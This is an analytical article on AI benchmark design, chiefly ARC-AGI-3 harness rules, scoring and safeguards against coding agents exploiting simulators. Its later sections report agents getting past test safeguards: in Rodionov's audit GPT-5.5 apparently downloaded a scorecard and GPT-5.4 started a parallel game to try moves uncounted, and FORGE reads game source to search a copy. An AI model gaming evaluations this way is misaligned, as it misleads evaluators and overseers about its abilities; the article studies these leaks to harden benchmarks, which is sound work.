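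The history of the first ARC benchmark, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids, mostly fits this account. The winner of its first contest, which drew 913 teams in 2020, solved about 20% of the private test puzzles by searching for combinations of hand-crafted grid operations that reproduced each puzzle's examples. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this style dominated for the next three years. Then in 2024, systems that continued to train during the test reached 53.5%. The 2020 winner didn't rely only on human knowledge, though, since it also used brute-force search, one of the two methods that Sutton recommends.

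That entry also shows why a held-out set can't enforce a limit on hand-written knowledge. The test puzzles were new to the program, but a person who had studied the public puzzles could choose operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, that were likely to be useful on the new ones too.

*A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) defends built-in structure. The image-recognition networks that Sutton counts as a victory for learning rely on a built-in human idea, that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. In Brooks's view, human ingenuity has moved into designing the networks and preparing the data. The MineRL results support this, since the restricted entries still reflected what their developers knew about the diamond task.

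The 2021 NetHack contest can't settle the dispute. Symbolic agents were far ahead, but Sutton also expects hand-written knowledge to be ahead at first. An organiser doesn't have to take a side, because a disagreement about which research works best over decades is no reason to disqualify an entry that works today.

Sutton's argument does give organisers a reason to keep a separate record of what learning can do. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, neural agents reached nearly five times the median score of the previous year's baseline. Symbolic agents took the top three places overall, so a list of only those places would have left out this progress.

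### The June 2026 ARC-AGI-3 entries

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the top three entries, as of the end of June 2026, in a contest where developers build agents around open language models.

The winner, "The Duck" by Tufa Labs, lets a model write and run Python code as it plays. The team reported that hand-crafted tools made the model worse and that letting it improvise worked better. They credited their gains to better base models and to showing the model images as well as text. But the agent can still call helper functions, including one that divides the screen into regions.

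Reki, the runner-up, has hard-coded rules for clicking. When the agent clicks to explore, or has no better action, it prefers small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. A second rule stops the agent from clicking on a type of object for the rest of the level if clicks on that type have never changed anything.

These two rules belong at different points on the scale, so an organiser who ruled on "Reki's click heuristics" as a single item would get one of them wrong. The first relies on how game designers tend to draw buttons, and would help mainly in this benchmark and similar-looking games. The second assumes only that things of the same type behave alike, so it would help anyone faced with an unfamiliar website or control panel.

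The third entry, "forge", had optional components for proposing several actions and choosing among them, but its best run had them all switched off.

Two of the three developers thus did better with less hand-written help, as Sutton would predict. But the evidence is weak, because ARC Prize gives no scores with and without each feature, and the winner used a different model from the other two. Nobody can tell from the ranking whether Reki's click rules helped or hurt. Reki's developer made each feature easy to switch off, so anyone with access to the test could find out.

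### Write the limit down

Organisers could ask every entrant for switches like Reki's. For the grid puzzle, the rule might read: "The agent may contain general assumptions about objects, space and movement, and methods that are useful outside this benchmark, such as route-finding. It may not contain rules about what particular colours or shapes do in these puzzles. Entrants must list every hand-written rule and provide a way to turn each one off."

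The organiser should follow the definition of "general" with a few pairs of examples, as in MineRL, because entrants will disagree about the word however carefully it is defined. For instance, the rules could allow "try things you haven't tried yet" and forbid "try yellow things first". On its official leaderboard, ARC Prize similarly tries to discount gains from what it calls domain-specific overfitting.

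The rule also has to cover every place where a person can put knowledge. If an agent is built on a language model, a developer can write "small bright squares are usually keys" into the prompt, which has the same effect as writing it in code. Developers can also add knowledge through demonstrations recorded by a hand-written program, or through practice games they design to resemble the test.

If the benchmark has enough entrants, an open track is worth running alongside the restricted one. Developers can enter hand-written agents there honestly, and the scores show how much of the task people already know how to code by hand. If those agents score 95%, the restricted track can still test whether a machine can learn the task, but the organiser can no longer call the task unsolved.

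## A worked case: which harnesses ARC-AGI-3 accepts

ARC Prize had to decide which harnesses to accept for ARC-AGI-3, and it changed its policy within six months. In March 2026 it kept harnesses off the benchmark's official leaderboard. By September it was publishing two scores for the same model, one of them with a harness that used features designed by the model's developer.

### Games without instructions

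*ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize paper that introduced the benchmark, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so the player can take as long as it needs to think. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes finishes it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

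ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, so these games pass through the providers' servers and could leak. It keeps another 55 fully private for its annual competition. An earlier version had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one.

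Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without preparation. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

### How moves become a percentage

The benchmark's score, RHAE (relative human action efficiency), compares the agent's moves on each level with a person's:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the agent took, and h is the human baseline. ARC Prize sets h to the median number of moves among people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even.

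Suppose the human baseline is 10 moves and the agent takes 100. The agent scores (10/100)², or 1%, for the level, instead of the 10% it would get without the square. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that inefficient solutions get low scores.

This agent would score zero on the official leaderboard because, to limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves, which here is 50. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

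The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with unfinished levels counted as zero. It can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight, so an agent that finishes the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%, however fast it is. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The 1.15 cap in the formula is meant to keep one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score, but the paper's text and formula give different maximum scores for a level. The text gives 115%, while the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132.25%.

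The difference hardly affects weak agents, but it determines how much a strong agent's extra speed on one level can make up for slowness on another. In a five-level game, for example, an agent might reach the limit on the first four levels and face a human baseline of 50 moves on the last. Under the formula, it could take 83 moves on that last level and still score 100% for the game. With a true limit of 115%, it could take only 59. Since the leading models now score close to 100%, ARC Prize should say which limit it uses.

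OpenAI also estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, well short of 100%. The average is this low partly because the baseline comes only from people who finished the level, while anyone who didn't finish gets zero for it.

RHAE counts only moves in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the system. The choice of harness matters so much here because a harness can do a lot of uncounted work that improves the score by saving moves.

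### The March 2026 rule

Every model needs some software to show it the screen and pass its move to the game. When ARC Prize ruled out harnesses, it meant that this software should be minimal and the same for every model. The prompt told the model, in five short sentences, that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize provided no tools, but it accepted that a provider might run some behind its own interface, where outsiders can't see them.

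Under these conditions the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize wanted the official leaderboard to show how close models are to human-level general intelligence. It compared them with a person who arrives at the testing centre having never heard of the benchmark. It named two kinds of overfitting that would spoil this comparison.

*Task-specific overfitting* means that the agent, or the person who built it, already knows the games used for scoring. The program that replays human moves on the public games is the extreme case. Because nobody can prove that a developer hasn't looked at the public games, ARC Prize decided never to put public scores on the official leaderboard.

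*Domain-specific overfitting* means building an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on thousands of imitation games or writing a harness full of strategies for this type of puzzle. ARC Prize even counted hand-picking the model's tools for this benchmark.

Hidden games deal with the first problem but not the second. The winner of the 2020 ARC contest had already shown this with its hand-crafted grid operations. The ban on harnesses was meant to address the second.

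The evidence for the ban came from an experiment in which researchers built harnesses with access to only three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on all 25. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its past moves, so it didn't have to keep every screen in its context. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

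ARC Prize concluded that models could read the screens and use the controls well enough, since Opus 4.6 needed only the right harness on TR87. That conclusion seems sound. ARC Prize also concluded that success with an engineered harness on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

The TR87 result doesn't fit the second conclusion well. TR87 isn't one of the three games ARC Prize says the builders targeted, so the 97.1% looks like a success on an unseen game. Together, the two results suggest that the harness carried over to some new games but not others. A later score also suggests this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most results are self-reported, lists a score of 50.2% on the public games for an agent from the Duke team that searches its game logs in the same way.

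The 2026 competition gives stronger evidence against the broad form of the claim. Its entrants build agents specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and the final test uses games they have never seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Agents made for this benchmark can evidently handle new games within it, but the harness experiment didn't test whether they are any better at other kinds of tasks.

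### OpenAI's objection

The ban rested on the assumption that a bare setup affects all models equally. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the setup had handicapped its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, which OpenAI found odd for a model that had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics.

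It looked at Sol's games and found two causes. Like other reasoning models, Sol works through a problem in private text before it answers. The official software discarded this text after every move. It kept Sol's past moves and the short notes written beside them, but not the plans behind them. Sol therefore had to work the game out again each turn.

The software also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 42 screens, and fewer if a move produces an animation. ARC Prize says one level of a public game takes about 50 moves. If a model took that many, its first moves would be dropped from the record before it finished the level.

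OpenAI changed two settings in its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

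The experiment is limited because OpenAI tested its own model on games that anyone can study. The headline result also combines the two settings, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. The explanation is still convincing, because any player would do worse if they forgot their plan after every move.

The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was less convincing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games, but the official leaderboard uses the semi-private ones. With the official software, Sol had scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, so the comparison may well have favoured OpenAI.

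The Decoder reports that Chollet, replying for ARC Prize, kept the ban on harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He said general API settings were acceptable if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. Different settings for different providers would make comparisons less equal, but he could accept that if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

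This was a change from March, though ARC Prize had already begun to address memory. Around the start of June, its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited the model to carry notes forward with each move. So ARC Prize had noticed that memory was a problem before OpenAI complained, but had left the model to solve it.

Chollet's answer depends on whether a setting is available to every customer and on why the company developed it. Outsiders can check availability, but the company's reason is much harder to check.

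### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. According to its *Official Testing Policy*, the Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing a long conversation, such as preserved reasoning and compaction. Tools are off by default in both.

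ARC Prize writes that the two scores measure different things. The Standard score measures how well a model plays with the same minimal harness as its competitors, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well it plays with the kind of memory that its paying customers can use.

The first pair of scores, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, was 62.7% and 99.9%. These are its best results under each condition, at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it moves. ARC Prize also published the scores for each level, with the cost of each run on the semi-private games.

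| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning raises the score a lot with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapter. One would expect this if the Standard harness makes the model redo work that the adapter lets it keep. The adapter runs were also cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer moves and didn't have to restart its reasoning.

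TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from the record it keeps of the game, and not only from the hidden reasoning that OpenAI stressed in July.

These results largely support OpenAI's complaint, this time on hidden games. But they don't show that the Standard harness is a bad test. The model is told that its reply will carry over, and it can write anything there. Astra scores lower partly because it takes poor notes, and other models do better. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% with the Standard harness, compared with 70.3% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

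| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (condition inferred) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Fable figure in the last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. The scores it lists for the other models in the table are their adapter scores, so Fable's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score too.

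The ranking depends on the condition. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon scores almost as high as Fable 5.2 with the adapter but more than 30 points lower without it. The first column is probably more useful to a company that builds its own software around a model through a generic interface, and the second to one that will use the provider's memory features. The second column can also no longer separate models that score close to 100%.

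ARC Prize handled the change fairly in one respect. It kept the old scores, without calling them wrong, and added a second measurement, so earlier results still mean what they did when ARC Prize published them.

It has been less careful about labels. Its policy is to mark every result with the harness used, but a single column on the results page lists a Standard score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and an adapter score of 99.95% for GPT-6. TNW found the same mismatched comparison in much of the press coverage of GPT-6 Astra, including its own, and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for GPT-6 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months. OpenAI used the higher adapter score in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and said the model "saturates" the benchmark.

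The cost limit has a similar problem. The testing policy caps a run on the semi-private games at $10,000, but every run in the cost table above exceeded that. An entrant who designed a cheaper system to stay within the published limit could reasonably complain.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Outside teams had reached similar scores earlier with harnesses that do far more than preserve memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced one called Schema. It makes the model decide what the objects in a game are, then write its own simulator, check it, and plan in it, much as *Twin*'s agent does. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

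The second score is useful because OpenAI tested the same model on the same games.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Preserved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

On these figures, the two memory settings that OpenAI wanted recognised added 25 points to Sol's score, and Schema, a purpose-built harness, scored another 57 above that. The settings therefore produced less than a third of the gain that Schema did.

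Reruns inflate the Schema scores, however. Zeng and colleagues first ran every game with one model or setting. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with another (Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8, or Sol at its maximum effort) and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule and applied it to every game, but keeping the higher score raises the average even if the agent is no better. Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game half the time and 60 the other half. One run averages 80. If its developers rerun every 60 once and keep the better score, the average rises to 90.

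The rule also relies on seeing the score to decide which games to repeat, and a player in the test doesn't have that information. The total then leaves out the moves from the discarded attempt. The score after the first run would be fairer to compare with other results.

TNW reports that NVIDIA built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model, is now* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news story, gives the score as 100% and describes the harness as a supervisor that manages the model's memory. But the 30.2% is ARC Prize's official score on hidden games, whereas outside teams develop and score their harnesses on the public ones, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The gain is probably large, but estimating it properly would require Opus 5's score on the public games without the harness.

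Like NVIDIA and Schema, three other agents on the community leaderboard had scored 99% or more on the public games by the end of July, at costs between $400 and $2,986. Each either wrote a program to represent the game or checked its theories about the rules against recorded moves. The approach doesn't guarantee success, since an agent from May that also built such a program scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. The underlying models had improved in the meantime, which may explain much of the difference.

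None of these scores can rule out task-specific overfitting, because the developers could play all 25 games while they were building. A team with an excellent general method and a team that had adjusted its prompts to each game could both reach 99%. ARC Prize illustrates this with its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scores 95.3% and appears to be the program that replays human moves. Readers also can't convert a public score into a hidden one, because ARC Prize has revised its view of which games are harder. It called the public games easier than the private ones in its paper, but calls them harder than the semi-private ones in its current policy.

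### Memory, tools and strategies

In March, ARC Prize ruled out any harness that provided more than a bare interface. The rule was short, but it did not distinguish between three very different kinds of help.

Memory should count as part of the model. The people who set the human baseline could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that can't has a harder task than they did. Preserving a model's reasoning between moves helps with almost any long task and adds no information about ARC-AGI-3. The model still has to do the four things the benchmark is supposed to measure: explore, model the game, set goals, and plan and carry out a route to them.

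Compaction involves choosing which parts of a conversation to keep, and a provider could still abuse this by tuning it to keep a list of what each colour does in a grid game. Chollet's condition that every customer must have the setting helps, because a summary tuned to puzzles would suit most customers' work poorly. Publishing the Standard score as well gives readers a result that doesn't depend on the provider's design.

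General tools are harder to classify. A model that can run code can search its records exactly, test a theory about the rules in a fraction of a second and try out thousands of plans. The human testers had no such tools, so a model's score with tools is not a like-for-like comparison with theirs. But programmers and office workers will use these models with code tools switched on. ARC Prize classes hand-picked tools as domain-specific overfitting, which is too strict if the tools come with the product.

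General tools may help an agent considerably, but their contribution is hard to measure. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that runs on Codex's ordinary software. It keeps confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files, and it has no exploration method trained for the games. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. But one of the selected entries also used model weights that Frieder had trained on recordings of the agent at work, and the paper attributes the results to a combination of many choices. In May, ARC Prize tried OpenClaw, an existing general agent with memory and code execution, and it scored only 5.2%.

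The best way to handle tools would be to add a third published condition, in which each model gets the standard tools of its provider's product and no tools written for games. This condition would need close supervision, because an agent that can run code may find a way to read the game's code.

Strategies written for the benchmark should stay off the official leaderboard, even when they are good. Schema writes down how a game works, tests the description and plans from it. That method might help anyone faced with an unfamiliar machine, and it is far more general than Reki's hand-written preference for small shapes in rare colours. But the official claim is about systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, and people who had studied these games designed Schema to play them. Its developers could make the case that it is a general method by running it unchanged on something else,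 such as an undocumented piece of software.

Agents like this can enter the competition, where ARC Prize pays for the kind of engineering that it keeps off the official leaderboard. The two rules don't conflict, because the competition tests what people can build with open models and limited hardware.

The line between a harness's strategy and a model's ability will keep moving. ARC Prize predicted in its paper that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning already had. Within months, it observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to plan with them. In July, that procedure had to be built into the Schema harness, but by September the model was doing something similar without a harness.

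When the model comes up with the method itself, it should get the credit, just as an agent that learns PHYRE's physics deserves its score. Astra may have picked up the habit from training on science, programming and games of all kinds. But it may instead have come from training on thousands of imitations of ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize counts as domain-specific overfitting. An organiser couldn't detect that by inspecting the harness.

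## Keep coding agents from using a hidden copy of the simulator

A ban on simulator calls is easy to enforce when an agent can only press the game's buttons. Coding agents are harder to restrict, because they write and run programs as they play and can use anything their machine can reach. They may start a second copy of the game, read the game's files or look up a solution online, even if their developers never intended it.

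### Why the score doesn't reveal a private copy

Because ARC-AGI-3's score counts only moves in the official game, search in a private copy is free.

Suppose the grid puzzle were scored with RHAE, the metric ARC-AGI-3 uses, and the human baseline were 12 moves. The copier plays its 12 moves and scores 100%. The explorer takes 60 moves and scores (12/60)², or 4%. If the copier's 1,600 simulator calls counted as moves, it would score less than 0.01%.

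A baseline of 12 is harsh, since people new to the puzzle have to explore too. With a baseline of 30, the explorer would score 25%, but the copier would still score 100%.

Copies of the public games are easy to get. According to ARC Prize's *Actions*, developers can run as many instances as they want on their own computers, at about 2,000 frames a second. Developers need this access to build anything, but the reliability of a score from a developer's own computer then depends on how well the agent is kept from using the spare copies.

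### An agent that writes its own simulator

Search in a private simulator is legitimate if the agent worked out the simulator for itself. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests an agent that does this, much like the one in *Twin*. Rodionov's agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and keeps an executable world model, a program that holds its current theory of the game.

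The agent starts with empty templates for how moves change the game, how to draw the resulting screen, and how to plan, and it fills them in as it plays. A checking program replays every recorded move in the agent's model of the game and compares the predicted screens with the real ones. To carry out a plan, the agent can use another program that plays one move at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction. A controller script also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its model, because a model full of special cases may fit every past move and still fail on the next level.

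Rodionov had taken precautions against leaks from the start. The agent ran in an isolated container, the game software ran behind a server, and the prompt mentioned neither the game's real name nor ARC. But the agent could still work out the game's name from its surroundings, it had internet access, and nothing stopped it from starting a second game.

An audit of the old runs found that some agents had used these openings. In one run, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a published scorecard or something similar. In an older one, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a parallel game, where it could try moves without using up any in the original game. In several other runs, agents tried web searches but apparently found nothing useful. Rodionov saw no strong evidence that the leaks had helped much, apart from the one download, but still discarded all the old results, closed the openings and ran the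 games again.

That was the right decision, partly because the leaks had also spoiled Rodionov's comparison of the full agent with simpler versions. Some of the simpler versions seemed to do about as well as the full one. But the simpler versions, which had fewer instructions about how to work, were more likely to use the leaks. Nobody could tell whether the missing parts were unnecessary or whether the leaks had made up for them.

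In the new runs, the agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and finished 15 of them. With GPT-5.4 it scored 41.29% and finished 8. It played each game once, and the results varied a lot. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Outages and usage limits cut several runs short, and Rodionov kept those scores instead of restarting. Hard games take longer, so they get interrupted more often, and restarts would have replaced mostly low scores.

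### Which parts of the method matter

Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), repeated the comparison without the leaks. The textual agent only had to keep a written description of the game, and the executable agent also had to maintain a program. A third version added the prompts to simplify, and a fourth added the checking programs and fixed templates. All four could write and run code at any time.

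| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | With simplification | With checking too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16% | 33.54% | 30.60% | 39.16% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67% | 44.72% | 53.10% | 53.72% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85% | 51.16% | 58.35% | 65.64% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51% | 69.70% | 73.09% | 74.78% |

Checking against past moves seems to help, since the version that did so came first in every row. If all four versions were equally good, one of them would come first in every row by luck only about one time in 64. But each cell comes from a single pass through the games, so the narrow wins are weak evidence on their own. The checking version also had templates that the others lacked, and it used far more computation.

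Requiring the agent to write a program didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agent did better when it kept notes and wrote small throwaway scripts. The choice of model and effort mattered more than anything in the method, taking the textual version from 34% to 73% with the same instructions.

The checking version, run with GPT-5.6 Sol at its two highest effort settings, finished every public level with a score of about 99% and in less than half the human baseline's moves. The textual version also finished every level at maximum effort, with 41% fewer moves than the baseline. Rodionov treats these results only as evidence that the public games have become too easy, because the model was released after the games and may have trained on them.

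These results mean that an honest agent can now look like the copier on an organiser's scoreboard. A near-perfect score in very few moves used to be a warning sign, but it is now weak evidence by itself. So is whether the agent's files contain a simulator program.

### Inferred models and copied ones

An inferred model contains only what the agent has observed, plus its guesses. The checking program can confirm that the model fits past moves, but not that it's right about situations the agent hasn't met. In the grid puzzle, the explorer's model may reproduce every move so far and still be wrong about the door, while a copy of the simulator is right about the door before the agent has touched it.

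An agent that infers a game's rules should make wrong predictions and then correct them, and a dated record of its model will show when it learned each rule. If a rule appears in the model before the agent had any evidence for it, a reviewer should ask where it came from. The agent may simply have guessed it from general knowledge, such as that keys usually open doors. A long series of correct guesses about arbitrary rules would be harder to explain that way.

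FORGE, an agent for the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, plans using a copy of the game. Its code is on GitHub at johnlikescarrot/forge-arc-agi-3-agent. According to the automatically generated summary in Context7's *FORGE ARC AGI 3 Agent*, it finds the game's source file, loads the game from it and tries each possible action on a fresh copy. It then runs a breadth-first search over up to 500,000 states and plays the solution it finds. When it compares states, it can include values inside the game that never appear on the screen. If the search fails or runs out of time, a neural network that learns during play takes over.

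FORGE is unrelated to "forge", the agent that took third place at the June milestone. According to ARC Prize, that agent shows a language model pictures of the screen and asks it for the next move.

These games are hard for blind search even with an exact copy of the simulator. Context7's summary describes the search as strongest on the first level of a game, which is usually the simplest. Later levels count for more, so an agent that clears only the first of five can score at most 1/15, or about 7%, for the game. A coding agent with the same copy would be a bigger threat because it could read the rules and write a better planner for each level.

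FORGE's search needs the game's source code, which official scoring probably didn't provide. The ARC Prize starter kit downloads the public games' source code to developers' computers for practice. For the official score, Kaggle, the competition platform, reruns the agent on hidden games. ARC Prize's *Competition Mode* states that Kaggle forces agents to play the games through an interface and open each one only once. SciLayer Systems' *ARC-AGI-3 Kaggle Gateway Deployment Specification*, written by a competitor whose entries had completed this process, adds that a separate server supplies the games and that the setting for a local games folder stays blank.

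On that evidence, FORGE would have found no source files for the hidden games and would have fallen back on its neural network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because none of these documents explicitly rules out that the agent could have reached the hidden source, and FORGE doesn't appear to have a published official score that could help settle the question. A high local score from FORGE would show only that search works when the agent has the source.

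*ARC-SAGE* falls between FORGE and Rodionov's agent. Its workflow begins with reading a game's source code, decoding the disguised function names and working out how to win. A language model then writes its own world model from what it has read, and the system searches in that model. An organiser who allows "simulators written by the agent" would permit this, even though the game's rules came from the source code. A better rule is that the agent may search any model it built from what it saw in scored play.

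### RoboARC measures what access is worth

Some benchmarks deliberately let coding agents use the simulator. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 90 puzzles for simulated robots, such as separating interlocked parts or threading a rope through holes. In the Privileged condition, the agent has the simulator on its own machine. It can read the code and the exact state, and reset as often as it likes before submitting one motion for grading. In the Standard condition, the simulator runs in a separate container, and the agent gets camera images, sensor readings and a single attempt.

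| Agent's model | Privileged | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.1% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.3% | 30.7% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.4% | 4.1% |

Access to the simulator at least doubled the scores of the top four agents. It hardly helped GLM 5.3 Flash, so an agent has to be able to use the simulator well to benefit from it. Access also changed the ranking slightly. Opus 5.5 beat Gemini 4 Argon by seven points with the simulator and trailed it by one point without it, though the one-point gap is well within the variation between runs.

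Few of the successful agents searched the way the copier does. Of the 992 successful Privileged runs, 64% used a scripted series of positions, which the agent calculated from the exact geometry and corrected over a few trials. Another 31% contained a motion planner, usually one the agent had written itself. Only 5% searched by running the simulator many times or using a general-purpose optimiser. Half of the successful runs used seven or fewer stretches of simulation between resets, and failed runs typically used more.

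So a rule against "searching the simulator" would have caught about one in twenty of these runs, although all of them had access to exact information about the scene. To find out how much that information helped, Wang and colleagues gave it back to GPT-6 Astra piece by piece in the Standard condition. They used 15 puzzles that the model had solved with privileged access and failed without it.

| Information added to the Standard condition | Without resets | With resets |
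|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 42.2% |
| Positions of the parts | 28.9% | 51.1% |
| Shapes of the parts | 37.8% | 51.1% |
| Positions and shapes | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Positions, shapes and internal state | 71.1% | 93.3% |

Positions and shapes together add twice as much as the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense because a robot can't steer a part through a narrow gap unless it knows both where the gap is and how big the part is. An organiser who judged each kind of information by its separate effect would underestimate how much the two help together. Resets also matter, adding between 13 and 22 points in every row.

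These gains are probably larger than they would be on the full benchmark, because Wang and colleagues chose puzzles where access had seemed to make the difference. Each percentage also comes from only 45 attempts.

The puzzles are still hard with exact information. For nine of them, a standard planner that knew the exact geometry found 31 collision-free routes for the loose part, but the robot arm couldn't carry out any of them. The Privileged score is therefore good evidence of planning skill for someone who will have an accurate model of the workspace, while the Standard score is the relevant one for a robot that must rely on its cameras.

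*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another robotics benchmark for coding agents, withholds the grader's verdict as well as the simulator's state. An agent that can check whether it has succeeded can keep trying variations until one passes, and so use the grader as a small simulator. In *CodeActionBench*, the agent instead declares when it has finished, and a hidden program then judges the result. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts under these rules. ARC-AGI-3's competition mode similarly prevents agents from seeing their score during a run.

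### What each safeguard misses

*Running the game on a separate server* keeps its code and hidden state off the agent's machine, so the agent can't copy them. This is the most important safeguard, but the server may send more than the screen. In Rodionov's early setup, the server sent the game's real name, and the organiser's software on the agent's side was supposed to filter it out. An agent that can run code may bypass that software, so the server itself must not send that information.

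A separate server also doesn't stop an agent from building an approximate copy of the simulator. RoboARC's agents could download software packages, so they could probably have installed the same physics engine in the Standard condition. They would still have had to work out the parts' shapes and positions from the cameras, which is what that condition tests.

*Allowing one instance of each game per run* stops the agent from trying moves in a second game on the same server. Rodionov's current setup and ARC-AGI-3's competition mode both enforce this rule. It doesn't cover what happened before the run, as the software company Agno showed in August. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an Agno agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels with a perfect score, and that an official scorecard confirms the result.

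In that run, the agent had notes from playing the same games before. Agno then replayed the finished run through ARC Prize's server in competition mode to get the scorecard. The replay used one instance of each game and no forbidden resets, so it met every rule the server could check. The scorecard is good evidence that those moves win the games, but it can't show how anyone found them.

Bedi discloses all this and also reports a score of 96.15% for a run without earlier notes. The notes helped a weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, much more. It scored 37.33% on its own and 96.42% with GPT-5.6's notes. Testing on hidden games largely solves this problem.

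Strict time limits on official runs can also push honest developers towards less secure setups. ARC Prize closes a scorecard after 15 minutes without activity or 24 hours in total. Rodionov's agent sometimes spent more than 15 minutes revising its model and could need 48 hours for a hard game, so it had to run in local mode. ARC Prize's software did not block second instances of a game in that mode, and Rodionov had to add that protection separately.

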